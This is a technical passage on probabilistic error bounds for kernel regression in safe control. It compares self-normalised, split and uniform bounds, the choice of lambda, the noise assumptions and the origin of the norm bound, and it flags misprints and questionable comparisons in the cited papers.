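The regularisation part is the error that the weights a(x) would give on exact data. It is at most B sigma(x) by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier, which is why B appears in the scaling factor.

The noise part is harder, because there are infinitely many inputs x and the bound must cover them together. Think of g(x) = a(x)ᵀ v as a function of x. It is the curve that the regression would fit to the noise alone. Now measure the squared length of a function by

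‖g‖² + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)²/lambda,

which adds to the RKHS norm a penalty for large values at the data points. This length has a reproducing kernel of its own, whose value at (x, x) is sigma²(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |g(x)| to sigma(x) times the length of g. For the curve fitted to the noise, a short calculation gives the length, and the result is

|a(x)ᵀ v| ≤ sigma(x) √( vᵀK(K + lambda I)⁻¹v / lambda ).

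On the right-hand side, x appears only in sigma(x), and the noise appears only under the root. A bound on one random number therefore limits the effect of the noise at every input.

### Betting on the noise

To limit that number, imagine a gambler who suspects that the noise follows some function g, chosen in advance. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and after n readings has

exp( Σᵢ [ g(xᵢ)vᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2 ] ).

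The wealth grows if the noise tends to have the same sign as g, but the sub-Gaussian condition with s = g(xᵢ)/R implies that no bet raises the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative wealth that starts at 1 and never grows in expectation has a probability of at most delta of ever reaching 1/delta. This holds for all n at once, so the final bound needs no separate allowance for each update.

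A single g would detect only noise that resembles it. The gambler therefore spreads the initial stake over all functions, in proportion to their probability under a Gaussian process with covariance k/lambda. The average wealth has a closed form:

det(I + K/lambda)^(−1/2) × exp( vᵀK(K + lambda I)⁻¹v / (2R²) ).

The exponent contains exactly the number that needs a limit. Apply Ville's inequality and take logarithms: with probability at least 1 − delta, for every n,

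vᵀK(K + lambda I)⁻¹v ≤ R² ( ln det(I + K/lambda) + 2 ln(1/delta) ).

Mathematicians call this a self-normalised inequality, because it measures the accumulated noise on a scale set by the data points themselves. Together with the regularisation part, it gives the scaling factor

beta = B + (R/√lambda) √( ln det(I + K/lambda) + 2 ln(1/delta) ).

The infinite dimension of the RKHS makes a rigorous proof harder. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) averages over random functions and random number sequences at the same time. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler proof that applies the known finite-dimensional result to the first N coordinates of the space and then lets N go to infinity.

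A small example shows the noise averaging out. With the squared exponential kernel, s = 1, B = 1, R = 0.1, lambda = 0.01, delta = 0.05 and every reading at input 0, the bound on the error there is 0.42 after one reading (about four times R), 0.049 after 100 and 0.0055 after 10,000. It shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, slowed only by a slowly growing logarithm that is needed for the bound to hold uniformly.

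### Data chosen in the light of earlier results

The gambler must fix each bet before the next noise value arrives, but may use everything that came before. Likewise, each input xᵢ may depend on all earlier readings, so the bound still holds when a robot chooses its next experiment based on what it has learned so far.

This freedom is necessary for data from a running system, even when nobody plans the experiments. If the pendulum's next state is f(x(t), u(t)) plus noise from a gust of wind, that state is both a measurement and part of the next input, so each input contains the noise from the previous step. A theorem that required inputs to be independent of the noise would not apply to any recorded trajectory of such a system.

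This freedom is limited when an engineer discards data to save computation. Fiedler and colleagues state that their version of the bound works with any subset of the readings, including one that keeps the inputs with the largest posterior variance. The claim holds if the inputs were fixed in advance. On a trajectory, the decision to keep the i-th reading may use only information available before vᵢ. An engineer who keeps a reading because of where the system went next has selected it partly by its noise, which was not known beforehand. Lahr and colleagues' objection that probabilistic bounds can handle only growing data sets applies here.

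### Information gain

The determinant grows with the variety of the data. One can build it up reading by reading, because

ln det(I + K/lambda) = Σᵢ ln( 1 + sigmaᵢ₋₁²(xᵢ)/lambda ),

where sigmaᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) is the posterior standard deviation at xᵢ just before reading i. Readings in unexplored places add a lot and repeated readings add little. With lambda = 0.01 and s = 1, 100 readings at one input give a logarithm of 9.2, whereas 100 readings many length scales apart give 461. In the example above, beta would be 4.9 for the repeated readings and 22.6 for the scattered ones.

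Half of this logarithm is the mutual information between the noisy readings and the function, if f really were a draw from the Gaussian process and the noise were normal with variance lambda. The maximum information gain is its largest value over all possible choices of n inputs:

gammaₙ = max over x₁, ..., xₙ of ½ ln det(I + K/lambda).

gammaₙ depends on the kernel, the region, lambda and n, but not on the data the engineer collected. In a bounded region, new readings must eventually fall near old ones, so gammaₙ grows more slowly than n. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Chowdhury and Gopalan give a growth rate of order (ln n)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, they quote an older rate of n^(d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1))) times a logarithm. A newer result that Whitehouse and colleagues use lowers the exponent to d/(2ν + d), up to logarithmic factors.

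The pendulum model has three inputs: angle, angular velocity and torque. For ν = 3/2, the older exponent is 0.8 and the newer one is 0.5. The difference matters because beta grows like √gammaₙ, while the average sigma at the inputs visited shrinks like √(gammaₙ/n). The average width of the bound at those inputs is therefore of order gammaₙ/√n. With the exponent 0.8, this width grows with more data, and even with 0.5 it is not guaranteed to shrink.

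Whitehouse and colleagues solved this problem by increasing lambda with the planned number of readings. They studied the kernelised bandit problem, in which an algorithm looks for the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to measure it. The usual algorithm, GP-UCB, measures wherever mu(x) + beta sigma(x) is largest, and its losses are at most about the sum of the widths of the bound. For the pendulum's numbers, their choice makes lambda grow like n^(1/3) and the average width shrink like n^(−1/6). The average width is therefore guaranteed to shrink, but halving it takes 64 times as much data.

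Some researchers had hoped to remove a factor of √γₙ from the self-normalised inequality. Whitehouse and colleagues report that a 2023 lower bound by Tor Lattimore rules this out in general. More complicated bandit algorithms achieve better rates because they divide up the input region and do not try to locate f in the RKHS norm.

### Scaling factors since 2010

Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues introduced GP-UCB in 2010, with a scaling factor that Chowdhury and Gopalan give as √(2B² + 300 gammaₙ₋₁ ln³(n/delta)). The theorem behind this factor assumes noise with a known bound and sets lambda to the square of that bound. Control engineers soon adopted the theorem, but the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm made it useless as a numerical bound.

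Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis contained the self-normalised inequality for infinite-dimensional spaces, from which the determinant formula for beta follows. Almost no one working on kernelised bandits noticed the result. In *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), Durand, Maillard and Pineau derived their own extension to an RKHS, which Whitehouse and colleagues describe as a weaker rediscovery.

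In the same year, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved the version that became standard in safe learning:

beta = B + R √( 2(gammaₙ + 1 + ln(1/delta)) ), with lambda = 1 + 2/n.

The theorem avoids the large constants and covers all sub-Gaussian noise. But the engineer still needs a numerical value for gammaₙ, and the published growth rates omit the constant factors. The prescribed lambda is also far too large for a good sensor, and Reed and colleagues point out that it substantially increases the posterior variance. For the 100 repeated readings above, the determinant formula gives a bound of 0.132 with lambda = 1 and 0.049 with lambda = 0.01.

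In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues observed that control engineers rarely need gammaₙ. Someone analysing a bandit algorithm wants a guarantee before any data exist and has to assume the worst inputs, whereas an engineer verifying a controller already has the data and can compute the determinant of the actual kernel matrix. This takes almost no extra computation, since the matrix factorisation used to compute mu(x) also gives the determinant. This approach also works for custom kernels whose information gain nobody has studied. Their factor is the same as Abbasi-Yadkori's for lambda up to 1, and above that it has an extra n ln(lambda) under the root. In 2023, Whitehouse and colleagues published their simpler proof of the thesis result, explicitly to draw attention to it.

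To compare the factors, let B = 2, R = √lambda and delta = 0.001, and suppose that ln det(I + K/lambda) = 20 for 100 readings. Then gammaₙ is at least 10, and the table uses 10, the most favourable value.

| Scaling factor | What it needs from the data or kernel | beta |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, 2010 | gammaₙ | about 2,100 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, 2013 | determinant | 7.8 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017 | gammaₙ, with lambda = 1.02 | 8.0 |
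| Fiedler and colleagues, 2021, for lambda up to 1 | determinant | 7.8 |

The value of 7.8 is 2 + √(20 + 13.8). Practitioners often set beta to 2, which in this example would leave no room for noise, because B alone is 2. Even delta = 1, which gives zero confidence, would require a beta of 6.5. Fiedler and colleagues later showed in simulations that such shortcuts can cause safety failures when an algorithm tunes a controller.

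The factor of 7.8 is larger than necessary far from the data. There, mu(x) is nearly zero and sigma(x) is nearly s, so the bound is about 7.8s, although the norm bound alone guarantees |f(x)| ≤ 2s. The excess arises because the Cauchy–Schwarz step makes the noise part proportional to sigma(x), which is largest where the readings and their noise barely affect the prediction. The engineer can use whichever limit is smaller, and bounds from 2025 and 2026 treat the norm and noise parts separately.

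Two misprints matter to anyone who implements these formulas. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, prints Abbasi-Yadkori's factor without the square root on the determinant, although a rearranged version just below it is correct. This doubles ln det and would give 9.3 in the example, which is too wide but safe. The 2021 theorem omits the factor 1/√lambda in front of the noise term, although the proof contains it and the 2024 paper restores it. Without that factor, the bound is too narrow whenever lambda is below 1.

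### Choosing lambda

As in the deterministic bounds, lambda need not equal the noise variance. But the probabilistic theorem covers only one value of lambda, chosen beforehand, while the deterministic bounds hold for every lambda at once. An engineer who wants to try ten values and keep the narrowest bound can give each a failure probability of delta/10, which adds only 4.6 under the square root. If the inputs were fixed in advance, splitting delta is unnecessary because the width of the bound then doesn't depend on the noise.

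For fixed inputs and independent noise, Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound without a determinant:

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ B sigma(x) + R ‖a(x)‖ √( n + 2√(n ln(1/delta)) + 2 ln(1/delta) ).

This bound limits the total size of the noise vector but assumes that the vector points in the worst direction, so the noise does not average out in the calculation. For 100 repeated readings with lambda = 0.01, the bound is 0.129, more than twice the 0.049 from the self-normalised argument.

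### Numerical tests

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the 2021 bound fails for a fixed function. They generated 50 random functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 50 readings at random inputs and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. They set B = 2, R = 0.5 and lambda = 0.5, and counted a failure whenever the function left the predicted band at any of 1,000 grid points. They ran the test with a squared exponential and a Matérn kernel, both with length scale 0.2, for values of delta from 0.1 down to 0.0001.

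The band contained the function in all 500,000 data sets for each kernel. The average beta was between 4.20 and 4.88 for the squared exponential kernel and between 4.33 and 4.98 for the Matérn kernel. These values fit the printed formula, which omits the factor 1/√lambda. With that factor, the squared exponential value for delta = 0.01 would be at least 5.4 instead of 4.45. The band was therefore narrower than the theorem allows and still never failed, which suggests that the correct bound is quite conservative for functions like these.

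They then replaced beta with 20 evenly spaced values between 2 and the computed value, at delta = 0.01. With the Matérn kernel, even beta = 2 produced no failures. With the squared exponential kernel, the failure rate of the worst function rose far above 1% as beta approached 2.

The failure rate also depended on the method used to generate the test functions. The usual method adds kernel functions centred at random points, with random weights. The alternative combines functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, which gives functions that bend more sharply at the same norm. The shortcut of setting beta = 2 failed more often on these. A bound that looks needlessly wide on one set of test functions may be barely wide enough for others, and the theorem has to hold for all of them.

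A further test used the wrong kernel length scale in the regression, 0.5 instead of the true functions' 0.2. Of the 50 functions built from basis functions, 2 violated the bound more often than delta = 0.1 allows, and 13 did so at delta = 0.0001. None of the functions built from kernel bumps did. Testing only with bumps would therefore have made the wrong length scale seem harmless.

The opposite mistake, using a regression length scale of 0.2 for functions with length scale 0.5, caused no violations. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds unchanged in this case because the shorter length scale has the larger RKHS. The functions remain in that larger space, but their norm can grow by a factor of up to √(0.5/0.2), about 1.6, so a strict guarantee needs a correspondingly larger B.

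They also derived a wider band that tolerates a limited difference between the true and assumed kernels. It contained every function in the wrong-kernel test, but its average width was about 95. The functions have norm 2, so their values already lie between −2 and 2, and this band gives no usable information.

Their last example is controlling a mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force, known beforehand only to lie between −7 and 7. From 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, they computed a band with delta = 0.001 and passed it to an existing robust controller, which plans nine steps ahead and keeps a safety margin for the uncertainty. The band let the controller use a much larger part of the permitted states. The controller's guarantees hold for any force inside the band, so if the band is correct, they hold for the true force with probability at least 0.999.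 The misprint matters more here than in the other tests. If lambda equals the noise variance of 0.0001, the missing factor is 100, and a band computed from the printed formula would be too narrow to support the guarantee.

### What the noise assumption excludes

The sub-Gaussian assumption limits large errors and also requires the noise to have mean zero given the past. The second requirement excludes more cases in practice. A constant bias, such as the sensor offset described earlier, violates it. Reed and colleagues note that one can absorb a non-zero mean into f. This is harmless for a disturbance acting on the system, provided B covers the combined function. In a steady wind, for example, the regression learns the pendulum's motion including the average push, which is what a controller needs. Absorbing the mean doesn't fix a sensor offset, because the learned function then includes the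 offset.

Correlated noise also violates the condition, because the sign of the next error is predictable halfway through a long gust. Suppose the 100 repeated readings in the example all share one normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The engineer still computes the bound of 0.049 and reports 95% confidence, but the actual error exceeds 0.049 in about 62% of such experiments.

The theorems also assume that each input xᵢ is known exactly. If the same noisy sensor measures the state before and after a step, the recorded input is also wrong, and the resulting error depends on the slope of f. Each sensor error then affects two successive data pairs, first as an output and then as an input, so the errors become partly predictable from the past.

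The condition still excludes heavy-tailed noise. For noise with a double exponential (Laplace) distribution, E[exp(s vᵢ)] is infinite once s is large enough, so no value of R satisfies the condition. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the argument to sub-exponential noise, which includes the Laplace distribution, and derives matching thresholds for GP-UCB. Noise from a sensor with occasional extreme readings can have even heavier tails, for which E[exp(s vᵢ)] is infinite for every nonzero s. The gambler's expected wealth is then infinite after a single bet, so this proof method gives no bound.

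## Separating missing data from noise to get tighter bounds

A bound of the form beta sigma(x) allows too much for noise far from the data. For example, with a single reading at input 0, the squared exponential kernel, s = ℓ = 1, B = 1, R = 0.1, lambda = 0.01 and delta = 0.05, the determinant bound at input 3 is 4.26, of which 3.26 is the allowance for noise. But the reading has a weight of only 0.011 in the prediction there, so its noise typically shifts the prediction by about 0.001. Nearly all the uncertainty at input 3 comes from missing data. Several recent bounds therefore bound the error from each source separately.

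### Splitting the posterior variance

The earlier proofs split the error into an error on exact data, |f(x) − a(x)ᵀ fₙ|, and a noise part, |a(x)ᵀ v|, where a(x) = (K + lambda I)⁻¹ kₙ(x) holds the weights of the readings. The self-normalised argument bounds each part by a multiple of sigma(x). Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, treat both parts more precisely. By the reproducing property, the error on exact data is an inner product:

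f(x) − a(x)ᵀ fₙ = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to B times the length of the function on the right. The square of that length is k(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀkₙ(x) + a(x)ᵀK a(x). Since (K + lambda I) a(x) = kₙ(x), the last term equals a(x)ᵀkₙ(x) − lambda‖a(x)‖², and the whole expression reduces to

sigma²(x) − lambda‖a(x)‖².

So sigma²(x) is the squared worst-case error on exact data for functions of norm 1, plus lambda‖a(x)‖², which is the variance of a(x)ᵀv if the entries of the noise v are independent with variance lambda. Far from the data, the weights a(x) vanish and only the first term, which comes from missing data, remains. At a densely measured input, the noise term makes up nearly all of sigma²(x).

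Reed and colleagues bound the missing-data part by sigma(x)√(B² − c), as in their deterministic theorem, where c is the share of B² that the readings account for. This bound is smaller than that of Molodchyk and colleagues at some inputs and larger at others. With a reading of 0.8 at input 0 and a noise limit of w = 0.1, Reed's bound is 0.071 at input 0 and 0.572 at input 1, while Molodchyk's is 0.010 and 0.795. Both bounds always hold if the noise stays within its limit, so an engineer can use the smaller one at each input.

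### Noise at one fixed input

For the noise part, Reed and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a weighted sum of independent, bounded, zero-mean errors can stray from zero. Here it says that

P( |a(x)ᵀv| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2w²‖a(x)‖²) ).

Setting the right-hand side to delta and solving for t gives their probabilistic theorem. For each x, with probability at least 1 − delta,

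|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ sigma(x) √(B² − c) + w ‖a(x)‖ √(2 ln(2/delta)).

The noise term in the deterministic theorem is w Σᵢ|aᵢ(x)|. If the prediction averages n readings with equal weights 1/n, this term stays at w, while Hoeffding's term is 2.72 w/√n for delta = 0.05. Hoeffding's term is therefore smaller only when n is at least eight.

Molodchyk and colleagues prove a similar theorem for normal noise and extend it to sub-Gaussian noise:

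|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ B √(sigma²(x) − lambda‖a(x)‖²) + R ‖a(x)‖ √(2 ln(2/delta)).

The name "Wiener kernel" refers to a series expansion of random variables that goes back to Norbert Wiener, which gives the variance of the noise part. The multiplier √(2 ln(2/delta)) does not grow with the number of readings. The bound is provably narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's whenever det(I + K/lambda) exceeds 4, and narrower than the determinant-free bound of Fiedler and colleagues for two or more readings. But some of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because this bound is pointwise and the other two are uniform.

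Molodchyk and colleagues tested the new bound in safe Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for the maximum of an unknown function and measures only where an error bound certifies that a safety constraint holds. The function was a cubic polynomial on the interval from −5 to 5, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and delta = 0.001. Over 100 runs of 100 measurements, the average regret (the total shortfall from the maximum) was 117% higher with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound and 210% higher with Fiedler's than with the new bound. With the new bound, the certified region reached its final size after 20 measurements. Molodchyk and colleagues set B = 3 by fitting kernel functions to the true polynomial, which is impossible when the function is unknown.

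The safety guarantee stated for this algorithm does not follow from the theorem. The proof applies the pointwise bound to an input that the algorithm chooses based on the noisy data. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the weights to be independent of the noise, but the weights depend on all the measured inputs, and each input depends on earlier noise. The self-normalised bound avoids both problems, which is part of the reason it is wider.

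The same restriction applies to data recorded along a trajectory, where each noise value affects the later inputs and therefore the weights. Reed and colleagues state that their theorem is for independent data collected offline. Their tests meet this requirement because they drew starting states uniformly from the domain and simulated one time step from each. An engineer with a real machine would have to reset it to a planned state before every reading.

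### The largest width over a region

Reed and colleagues' corollary replaces epsilon(x) with its largest value over a region, but the bound is still pointwise. A small example shows how far the probability that it fails somewhere in the region can exceed delta.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, so far apart that the kernel values between them are practically zero, and 100 readings at each. Let f be zero everywhere, B = 1, w = 0.1 and √lambda = 0.01, and let every noise value be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. For delta = 0.05, the theorem gives a width of 0.028 at each input, and 0.027 of that comes from the noise term. The prediction at an input is almost exactly the average of its 100 readings. That average exceeds 0.028 in magnitude only if at least 65 of the 100 noise values have the same sign. This happens with probability 0.35%, well below the 5% that the pointwise guarantee allows.

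The bound fails independently at each input, however, so the probability that it fails for at least one of them is 1 − 0.9965¹⁰⁰, or about 30%. If the region in the corollary consists of these 100 inputs, the largest width is still 0.028, but the bound fails somewhere in the region in about 30% of data sets. Johannes Teutsch and colleagues also call the corollary nonuniform in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. A safety certificate that combines the error bounds of many regions needs all of them to hold at once, so the corollary does not support such a certificate at the stated confidence.

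For a finite set of inputs, the remedy widens the bound only modestly. Giving each of the 100 inputs a failure probability of 0.0005 raises the multiplier from 2.72 to 4.07 and the width from 0.028 to 0.042. The probability of any violation is then at most 5%.

### A uniform bound from a grid

A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so delta cannot be divided among them. Teutsch and colleagues divide it among the points of a fine grid and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the gaps. The grid has to place a point within a distance ζ of every input. The smallest number of points that achieves this is the covering number Z. For a region inside a d-dimensional cube with edge length r,

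Z ≤ (1 + √d r/(2ζ))^d.

Moving from x to the nearest grid point changes the kernel values by at most Lζ, where L is the kernel's Lipschitz constant. This limits the change in the weights a(x), and hence in the noise part. To cover every n as well, they give the n-th data set a share 1/pₙ of delta, with pₙ = π²n²/6, because these shares sum to one. For sub-Gaussian noise the result is

|f(x) − mu(x)| ≤ B √(sigma²(x) − lambda‖a(x)‖²) + q R ‖a(x)‖ + Δ, with q = √(2 ln(4pₙZ/delta)),

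for every x and every n together, with probability at least 1 − delta. The correction for the gaps is

Δ = q R √(Lζ/(2 lambda)) + (n L R ζ/lambda) √(2 ln(4pₙn/delta)).

A finer grid reduces Δ but increases Z. The cost is small because Z enters only through a logarithm.

The published theorem omits a division by lambda in the last term of Δ. Its proof assumes that no singular value of (K + lambda I)⁻¹ exceeds 1, but the general upper limit is 1/lambda, so the printed correction can be too small when lambda is below 1. Fixing this error requires a finer grid but hardly widens the bound. In the paper's one-dimensional test with 1,000 readings and √lambda = 0.1, keeping Δ at 0.001 raises q from about 9.1 to 9.3.

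The table again uses the single reading at input 0. The interval runs from −5 to 5 and the grid makes Δ = 0.01, which gives q = 6.0.

| Input | Determinant bound, uniform | Split bound, pointwise | Split bound, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 3.39 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

At the measured input, the determinant bound is narrower than the uniform split bound, because the grid raises the split bound's noise multiplier and noise matters there. Away from the reading, uniformity widens the split bound only slightly, and it is about three to four times narrower than the determinant bound. Someone who gives each bound half of delta can use the smaller one at every input. But the comparison assumes that the input was planned in advance. Teutsch and colleagues also treat inputs as fixed, so their bound, though uniform over x and n, does not cover inputs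 that depend on earlier noise.

### How fair is Reed's comparison?

Reed and colleagues compared their bounds with earlier ones on several simulated systems. One was a two-dimensional nonlinear system, for which they used 200 readings from the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, a squared exponential kernel and B = 10 for each component. The table gives the bounds for delta = 0.05, summed over the two components and averaged over 10,000 test inputs.

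| Bound | √lambda | Type | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, probabilistic | 0.01 | pointwise | 0.90 |
| Reed and colleagues, deterministic | 0.01 | deterministic | 1.31 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.1 | deterministic | 1.68 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, loosened form | 1.005 | uniform | 7.47 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.005 | uniform | 9.29 |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.1 | uniform | 350 |

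The best-known comparison, 0.90 against 7.47 and more, is between a pointwise bound and uniform ones. That difference alone cannot explain the gap, because the deterministic bound is only 1.31 even though it holds at every input with certainty, given the noise limit. This is a stronger guarantee than any of the last three rows provides.

The choice of lambda matters more. Setting √lambda near 1 inflates sigma(x) and also raises the actual average error from 0.11 to 0.32. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires this lambda, but Abbasi-Yadkori's allows any positive value. Reed and colleagues still used √lambda near 1 for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound because smaller values gave far worse bounds, 68.8 at √lambda = 0.02 and 178 at 0.01.

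Those results come from a looser version of the bound, in which Reed and colleagues replace ln det(I + K/lambda) with (n − 1)/lambda, for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1. At √lambda = 0.02, the replacement is 497,500. The log determinant cannot exceed 200 ln(1 + 1/0.0004), or about 1,565, and it reaches that value only if no reading carries information about another. Because the average bound is proportional to the scaling factor, using the determinant reduces the published 68.8 to at most 4.1, and probably less because many of the 200 inputs lie close together. Reed's probabilistic bound at the same lambda is 0.94, so its advantage over Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in this test is at most about fourfold, rather than the eightfold shown in the table.

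Reed and colleagues say their probabilistic bound is at least an order of magnitude smaller than earlier ones, but their results do not always support this, even with the loosened baseline. For a five-dimensional car model with the same kind of kernel and √lambda at a tenth of the noise limit, their bound averages 6.16 and the earlier one averages 14.0.

### Testing the uniform split bound

Teutsch and colleagues compared uniform bounds with other uniform bounds. They sampled up to 1,000 random inputs from an interval, square or cube with edges of length 10, repeated this 100 times, and measured the size of the uncertainty region by integrating each bound over the domain. They used a squared exponential kernel, B = 5, delta = 0.001 and noise limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

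In all these settings the new bound gave a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's determinant bound. Its relative advantage grew with the dimension, even though the covering number also grows, because 1,000 readings leave much more of a cube unexplored than of an interval, and the determinant bound is loosest there. With a linear kernel the two bounds were about equal.

Fiedler's determinant-free bound also uses ‖a(x)‖ for its noise part. With few readings, its average region was up to 7.5% smaller than the new bound's. But its multiplier grows like √n, and its average region became larger than the new bound's as data accumulated.

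They also used Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for both the noise's standard deviation and its hard limit, to derive a version for noise whose standard deviation is known and well below that limit. For 100 equally weighted readings, w = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.02 and delta = 0.05, the pointwise noise term falls from 0.027 to 0.008. In the tests, this version helped mainly in one dimension with many readings, where the prediction spreads its weight over many neighbours.

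The printed formula for the Abbasi-Yadkori baseline repeats the misprint from the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, with twice the logarithm of the determinant instead of the logarithm itself. If the code uses this formula, the noise part of the baseline is up to 41% too large and the reported advantage is somewhat overstated.

The same study includes a safe-control test, adapted from Lahr and colleagues, with a one-dimensional state:

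x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) − 1 + f(x(t)), with f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x).

The controller is given everything except f. At each state it computes the lowest-cost input with |u| ≤ 2.05 that keeps the next state above 0.05x(t) for every f within the error bound. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 where such an input exists. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest rate. Fiedler's bound gave the highest rate when data were scarce, by less than 1.1%, but the new bound did better with more data. After 1,000 readings, the new bound certified inputs at the most states, and their costs were close to those achieved when f is known exactly.

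A success here means that the controller found an input, which guarantees safety only if the error bound is correct. The test uses B = 1, which is smaller than the function's norm. The function is about 0.98 near x = 0.157 and about −0.98 near x = −0.157. The test's kernel has a length scale of 0.05 in the notation used here, so it barely links these two values, and they alone require a norm of about 1.4. Including the other peaks and troughs raises the minimum norm to about 2.0. The experiment still compares the widths of the three bounds, but none of their theorems guarantees safety in this test.

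### Correlated and heavy-tailed noise

The split bound treats a(x)ᵀv as a weighted sum of errors, so it can handle other kinds of noise with a different inequality for that sum. For correlated sub-Gaussian noise, Teutsch and colleagues replace R‖a(x)‖ with √(a(x)ᵀC a(x)), where C is a matrix that limits the size of the errors and how they vary together. In the earlier example of 100 repeated readings that share one normal error with standard deviation 0.1, treating the errors as independent gives a pointwise noise term of 0.027 for delta = 0.05, while the correct C gives 0.27. The engineer has to know C or an upper bound on it, for example from how long gusts usually last.

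Sub-exponential noise has heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise, but E[exp(s vᵢ)] stays finite for small s. The condition is

E[exp(s vᵢ)] ≤ exp(s²ν²/2) whenever |s| < 1/α,

and the pointwise noise term becomes the larger of √(2 ln(2/delta)) ν‖a(x)‖ and 2 ln(2/delta) α maxᵢ|aᵢ(x)|. When many readings share the weight, the largest weight is small and the noise averages out as before. When one reading dominates, its tail determines the width.

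If the engineer knows only that the noise variance is at most R², Chebyshev's inequality gives a pointwise noise term of R‖a(x)‖/√delta. The multiplier on R‖a(x)‖ is 4.5 for delta = 0.05 and 32 for delta = 0.001, compared with 2.7 and 3.9 for sub-Gaussian noise. Extending the bound to the whole grid makes it impractical, because the multiplier then grows with √Z instead of √(ln Z) and would be about 6,000 on the grid from the one-reading example. Teutsch and colleagues suggest keeping the pointwise version in such cases and accepting its weaker guarantee.

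Their other option is to replace every reading above a threshold with zero, which bounds the remaining errors. This restores the logarithm but requires a limit on the second moment of the readings, and therefore some knowledge of how large f can be. The threshold also has to rise with n.

A repeat of the control test used chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. The sub-exponential bound gave a region more than ten times smaller than the threshold method did, and more than a hundred times smaller than a 2019 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan for heavy-tailed noise. With the sub-exponential bound, the controller found certified inputs at 71.6% of test states after 1,000 readings. With the threshold method, its success rate fell to zero after 50 readings, and with the variance-only bound or the 2019 bound, it never found a certified input.

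## Where the norm bound and the kernel come from

Every error bound so far takes B and the kernel as given. B is easy to set too low. The control test in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* used B = 1 for a function whose norm is at least about 2. A value that is far too high is safe, but *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) notes that it widens the error bounds and can make a networked controller communicate more often. That paper and *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) both describe tighter certified bounds on the norm as an open problem.

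### Data give only a lower bound

For exact readings, the squared norm of f is the squared norm of the interpolant s plus that of the remainder f − s. The interpolant therefore has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the data, so ‖s‖ ≤ ‖f‖. But the data don't limit the norm of the remainder. A spike of any height h at an unmeasured input x can fit the data, and it adds at least h²/P(x)² to the squared norm, where P is the power function. For example, measuring sin(πx) only at whole numbers gives zero every time, so the computed ‖s‖ is 0 even though the function is not zero.

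Data can thus prove that a value of B is too small, but never that it is large enough. If the readings are noisy, the interpolant's norm can exceed the norm of f, because the interpolant also fits the errors. For example, f = 0 has norm zero. For a squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1 and two readings of this f with errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the interpolant has norm 2 if the inputs are 0.1 apart and norm 20 if they are 0.01 apart. A valid lower bound is the smallest norm among all functions that stay within the noise limit w of every reading.

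### When no value of B is large enough

A wrong length scale can put f outside the RKHS altogether. Let f be a bump of width 1, f(x) = exp(−x²/2), and let the engineer assume a squared exponential kernel with s = 1 and length scale ℓ. The frequency integral for the norm gives

‖f‖² = 1 / (ℓ √(2 − ℓ²)) for ℓ < √2,

and it diverges for longer length scales. The norm is 1 at ℓ = 1 and 1.9 at ℓ = 1.4, but at ℓ = 1.5 no finite B exists. A length scale that is too short does less harm. The norm is 1.2 at ℓ = 0.5 and 2.7 at ℓ = 0.1, though sigma(x) also grows between the data points.

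Considering only a small region does not help with this kernel. The functions in its RKHS are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere, and they tend to zero far from the origin, as every finite sum of bumps does. A nonzero constant, a straight line and a sine wave do not tend to zero, so none of them has a finite norm, even on a short interval.

This affects ordinary control problems. A pendulum's next angle is roughly its current angle plus the time step times its velocity, so an engineer who learns all of f with this kernel violates the standard assumption. Reed and colleagues also violate it in a test where they learn the linear function 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ with a squared exponential kernel and B = 10. The practical effect may be small, because functions with a modest norm can come very close to f, but the theorem as stated does not apply. On a bounded region,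 the function spaces of Matérn kernels contain all of these functions.

### From the range of f to its norm

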